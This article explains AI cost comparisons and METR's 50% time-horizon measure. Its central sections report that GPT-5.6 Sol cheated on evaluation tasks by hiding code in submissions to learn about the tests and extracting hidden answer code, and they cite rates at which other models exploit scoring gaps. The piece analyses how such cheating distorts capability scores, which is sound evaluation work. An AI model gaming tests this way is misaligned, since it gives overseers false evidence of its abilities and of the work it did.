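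GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both list at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). But according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI put Astra's cost per task at about 5% of Claude's on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work.

That figure should be read with some caution because OpenAI chose the comparison. It compared Astra at one step below maximum effort with Claude at maximum effort. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Claude's covered 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks in which another model took over from Claude. At a lower setting, Claude might have cost much less and scored only a few points lower. A fair comparison would plot several effort settings for each model, as ARC Prize does.

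A price cut can also account for only a small part of a fall in cost. OpenAI lowered Astra's token prices by 20% between GPT-6 and GPT-6.2, but reported that the cost on Agents' Last Exam had fallen to less than a third. If the mix of input and output was similar, the new version must have used less than 42% as many tokens. On GDPval v2, OpenAI's own test of longer professional projects, it produced only 22% fewer output tokens. Combined with the price cut, that would reduce the cost of output by about 38%, much less than the saving on Agents' Last Exam, so a company can't assume that savings on one kind of work will carry over to its own.

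Gundlach and colleagues (2025) estimated in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. To estimate how much came from better algorithms, they looked only at open models, where competition leaves sellers less room for high margins, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. They attributed the remaining improvement, about a factor of 3 per year, to algorithms, so any error in these adjustments changes the estimate.

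These figures compare prices at a fixed level of performance. A customer satisfied with last year's quality can pay far less for it this year, but many customers move to better models. Those who always switch to the strongest one may save nothing, because a newer model can cost more per token, use more tokens, or both. The price of reaching a given benchmark score may also fall faster than the price of the work the benchmark is meant to represent, if developers train small models on similar questions.

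## METR's three time horizons for one model

GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores came from separate runs in different harnesses, but the evaluation organization METR got three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol from a single set of runs. Sol often cheated, so its time horizon depended on how METR scored the cheating.

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests how well AI agents carry out long tasks on their own. Its best-known measure is the *50% time horizon*, which expresses a model's ability in hours of human work.

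### How the time horizon works

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed the time horizon because ordinary benchmark scores are hard to interpret in practical terms. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the longest horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

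METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures the length of a task. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and times them on most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so attempts of two and eight hours give √(2 × 8), or four hours. For some tasks, METR has no reliable times and uses estimates. Because the professionals haven't seen the project before, a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee two hours. Someone who already knew the code might finish it sooner.

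An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

probability of success = S(slope × (log of horizon − log of task length))

This is the curve from item response theory, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of ability and the logarithm of task length in place of difficulty. The probability of success is therefore 50% for a task as long as the horizon. Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours and a slope of 1, with base-2 logarithms, so each doubling of task length adds one unit of difficulty. The curve predicts success on 88% of one-hour tasks, 73% of two-hour tasks, 27% of eight-hour tasks and 12% of sixteen-hour tasks.

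Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a four-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for four hours. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so the agent doesn't have a 50% chance on every four-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

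The formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this with results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly increased between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but was close to the assumed pattern for shorter and longer ones. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

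### What METR counted as cheating

In June, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task within the expected limits. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests its work had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same basic harness.

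METR uses LLMs, keyword searches and manual checks to look for cheating. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change the scores. This process depends on judgement and can miss cheating, in which case the run counts as a success.

Sol is an extreme case of a common problem. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* mentions more than 100 solutions that METR judged to be cheating when it tested models that companies had shared with it for a risk report. METR thought the models had probably also made attempts to cheat that failed.

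### Three results from the same runs

METR normally counts a run with cheating as a failure. For Sol, it also calculated the horizon in two other ways:

| How cheating counts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (METR discards the run) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | not given |

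METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. The lowest would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The highest, 270 hours, is nearly seven weeks of full-time work and about 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings. If horizons double every four months, as they have recently, the choice of rule changes the estimate by about a year and a half of progress.

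The three estimates come from the same runs and differ only in how those runs are scored, so chance doesn't explain the differences, even though the first two intervals overlap. Each interval reflects how much an estimate might vary with other tasks or further runs, but not the uncertainty about which scoring rule to use.

In an invented example, a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves two honestly, passes six by cheating and fails two.

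| How cheating counts | Successes | Tasks counted | Success rate | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 2 | 10 | 20% | 6 hours |
| Not at all | 2 | 4 | 50% | 16 hours |
| As a success | 8 | 10 | 80% | 42 hours |

The last column applies the earlier formula with a slope of 1. METR's real calculation also includes many shorter tasks, which help determine the slope.

### What each rule measures

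Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model does the work as intended. This suits a company that wants to give an agent real programming work, because code that passes a test by reading the answers is useless to a customer. It is less suitable for measuring what the model can do, because nobody knows whether the model could have solved the tasks it cheated on honestly. In the example, it cheated on six tasks, so its success rate without cheating could be anywhere from 20%, if it could have solved none of them, to 80%, if it could have solved them all.

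Discarding the runs is meant to estimate the model's ability when it keeps to the rules, but it works only if the remaining tasks are similar to the ones removed. A model may be more likely to cheat when it is stuck. If the model in the example could have solved only one of the six removed tasks honestly, its true success rate would be 30%, and discarding the six would overstate it at 50%. A model may also take shortcuts on tasks it could easily have done. If it could have solved five of the six honestly, its true rate would be 70%, and discarding them would understate it.

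In Sol's case, discarding runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that determine where a strong model's curve falls below 50%. This probably explains why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

Counting cheating as success measures the ability to get a passing score by any means. That ability matters to anyone who relies on automatic tests to check an agent's work, and finding a flaw in a test environment can take skill. But the result makes little sense as a time horizon, because METR timed people solving the tasks honestly. A loophole in a 20-hour task might take only an hour to find, and counting the cheat as a 20-hour success would then credit the model with much harder work than it did. To measure cheating in human hours, METR would have to time people looking for loopholes.

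METR's usual rule seems the most defensible for a published score, as long as the cheating rate appears beside the score. The rule gives no credit for work the model didn't do, and it keeps the difficult tasks in the calculation.

### How conduct gets into a capability score

The usual rule still mixes capability with propensity. Suppose two models could each solve eight of the ten tasks honestly, but one cheats on six of those eight. The honest model scores 80% and the other 20%, although they are equally skilled. If the developer later trained the second model to stop cheating, its score would rise to 80% without any new skill. Part of an apparent capability gain between two versions of a model could therefore come from a change in conduct.

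So the 11.3-hour figure doesn't establish that Sol is only as capable as Claude Opus 4.6. METR relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. The conclusion is reasonable, but the trend is weak evidence about whether a particular model departs from it. OpenAI had to approve the post because METR had received confidential information, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

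METR believes that the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of a task can also affect how much the model cheats. An evaluator can try to remove opportunities to cheat, and METR had already changed or dropped some easily exploited tasks before it tested Sol. Repeating a task after closing the loophole would show whether the model can solve it without cheating, which rescoring the old run can't do.

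Models also differ greatly in how often they cheat. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports results from the testing company Gray Swan on 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra exploited gaps in the scoring in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Counting cheating as failure would hardly change GPT-6.2 Astra's score on such tasks, but it could lower Gemini 3.8 Flash's a great deal. A separate test of cheating like this one also gives readers a measure of conduct to consider alongside the capability score.

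### The shortage of long tasks

Sol's estimates would have been uncertain even if it had never cheated. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that are too hard for the model, and it has few that are too hard for the best models. METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for five of those 31 and estimated the rest. It now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set, and two of Sol's three estimates are above 16 hours.

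Claude Opus 4.6 shows the effect of this shortage. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the model's time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the number literally. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the model could solve some of METR's hardest tasks, which made it difficult to set an upper limit on its ability.

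Adding long tasks reduces this uncertainty. The January update increased the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But more tasks wouldn't settle how to score a model that cheats on them.

The human times also add some uncertainty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that allowing for errors in these times widened the horizons' intervals by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all the models in the same way leaves the rate of growth nearly unchanged. As far as the human times are concerned, the trend is therefore more reliable than any one model's horizon.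 Cheating doesn't affect all the models in the same way, because its rate varies so much between them.

METR has since moved towards harder tasks. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In November it published an updated time-horizon chart along with Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report.

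Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. In one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. A task like this has no hidden answer key for a model to find, though a model could still produce work aimed at impressing the graders.
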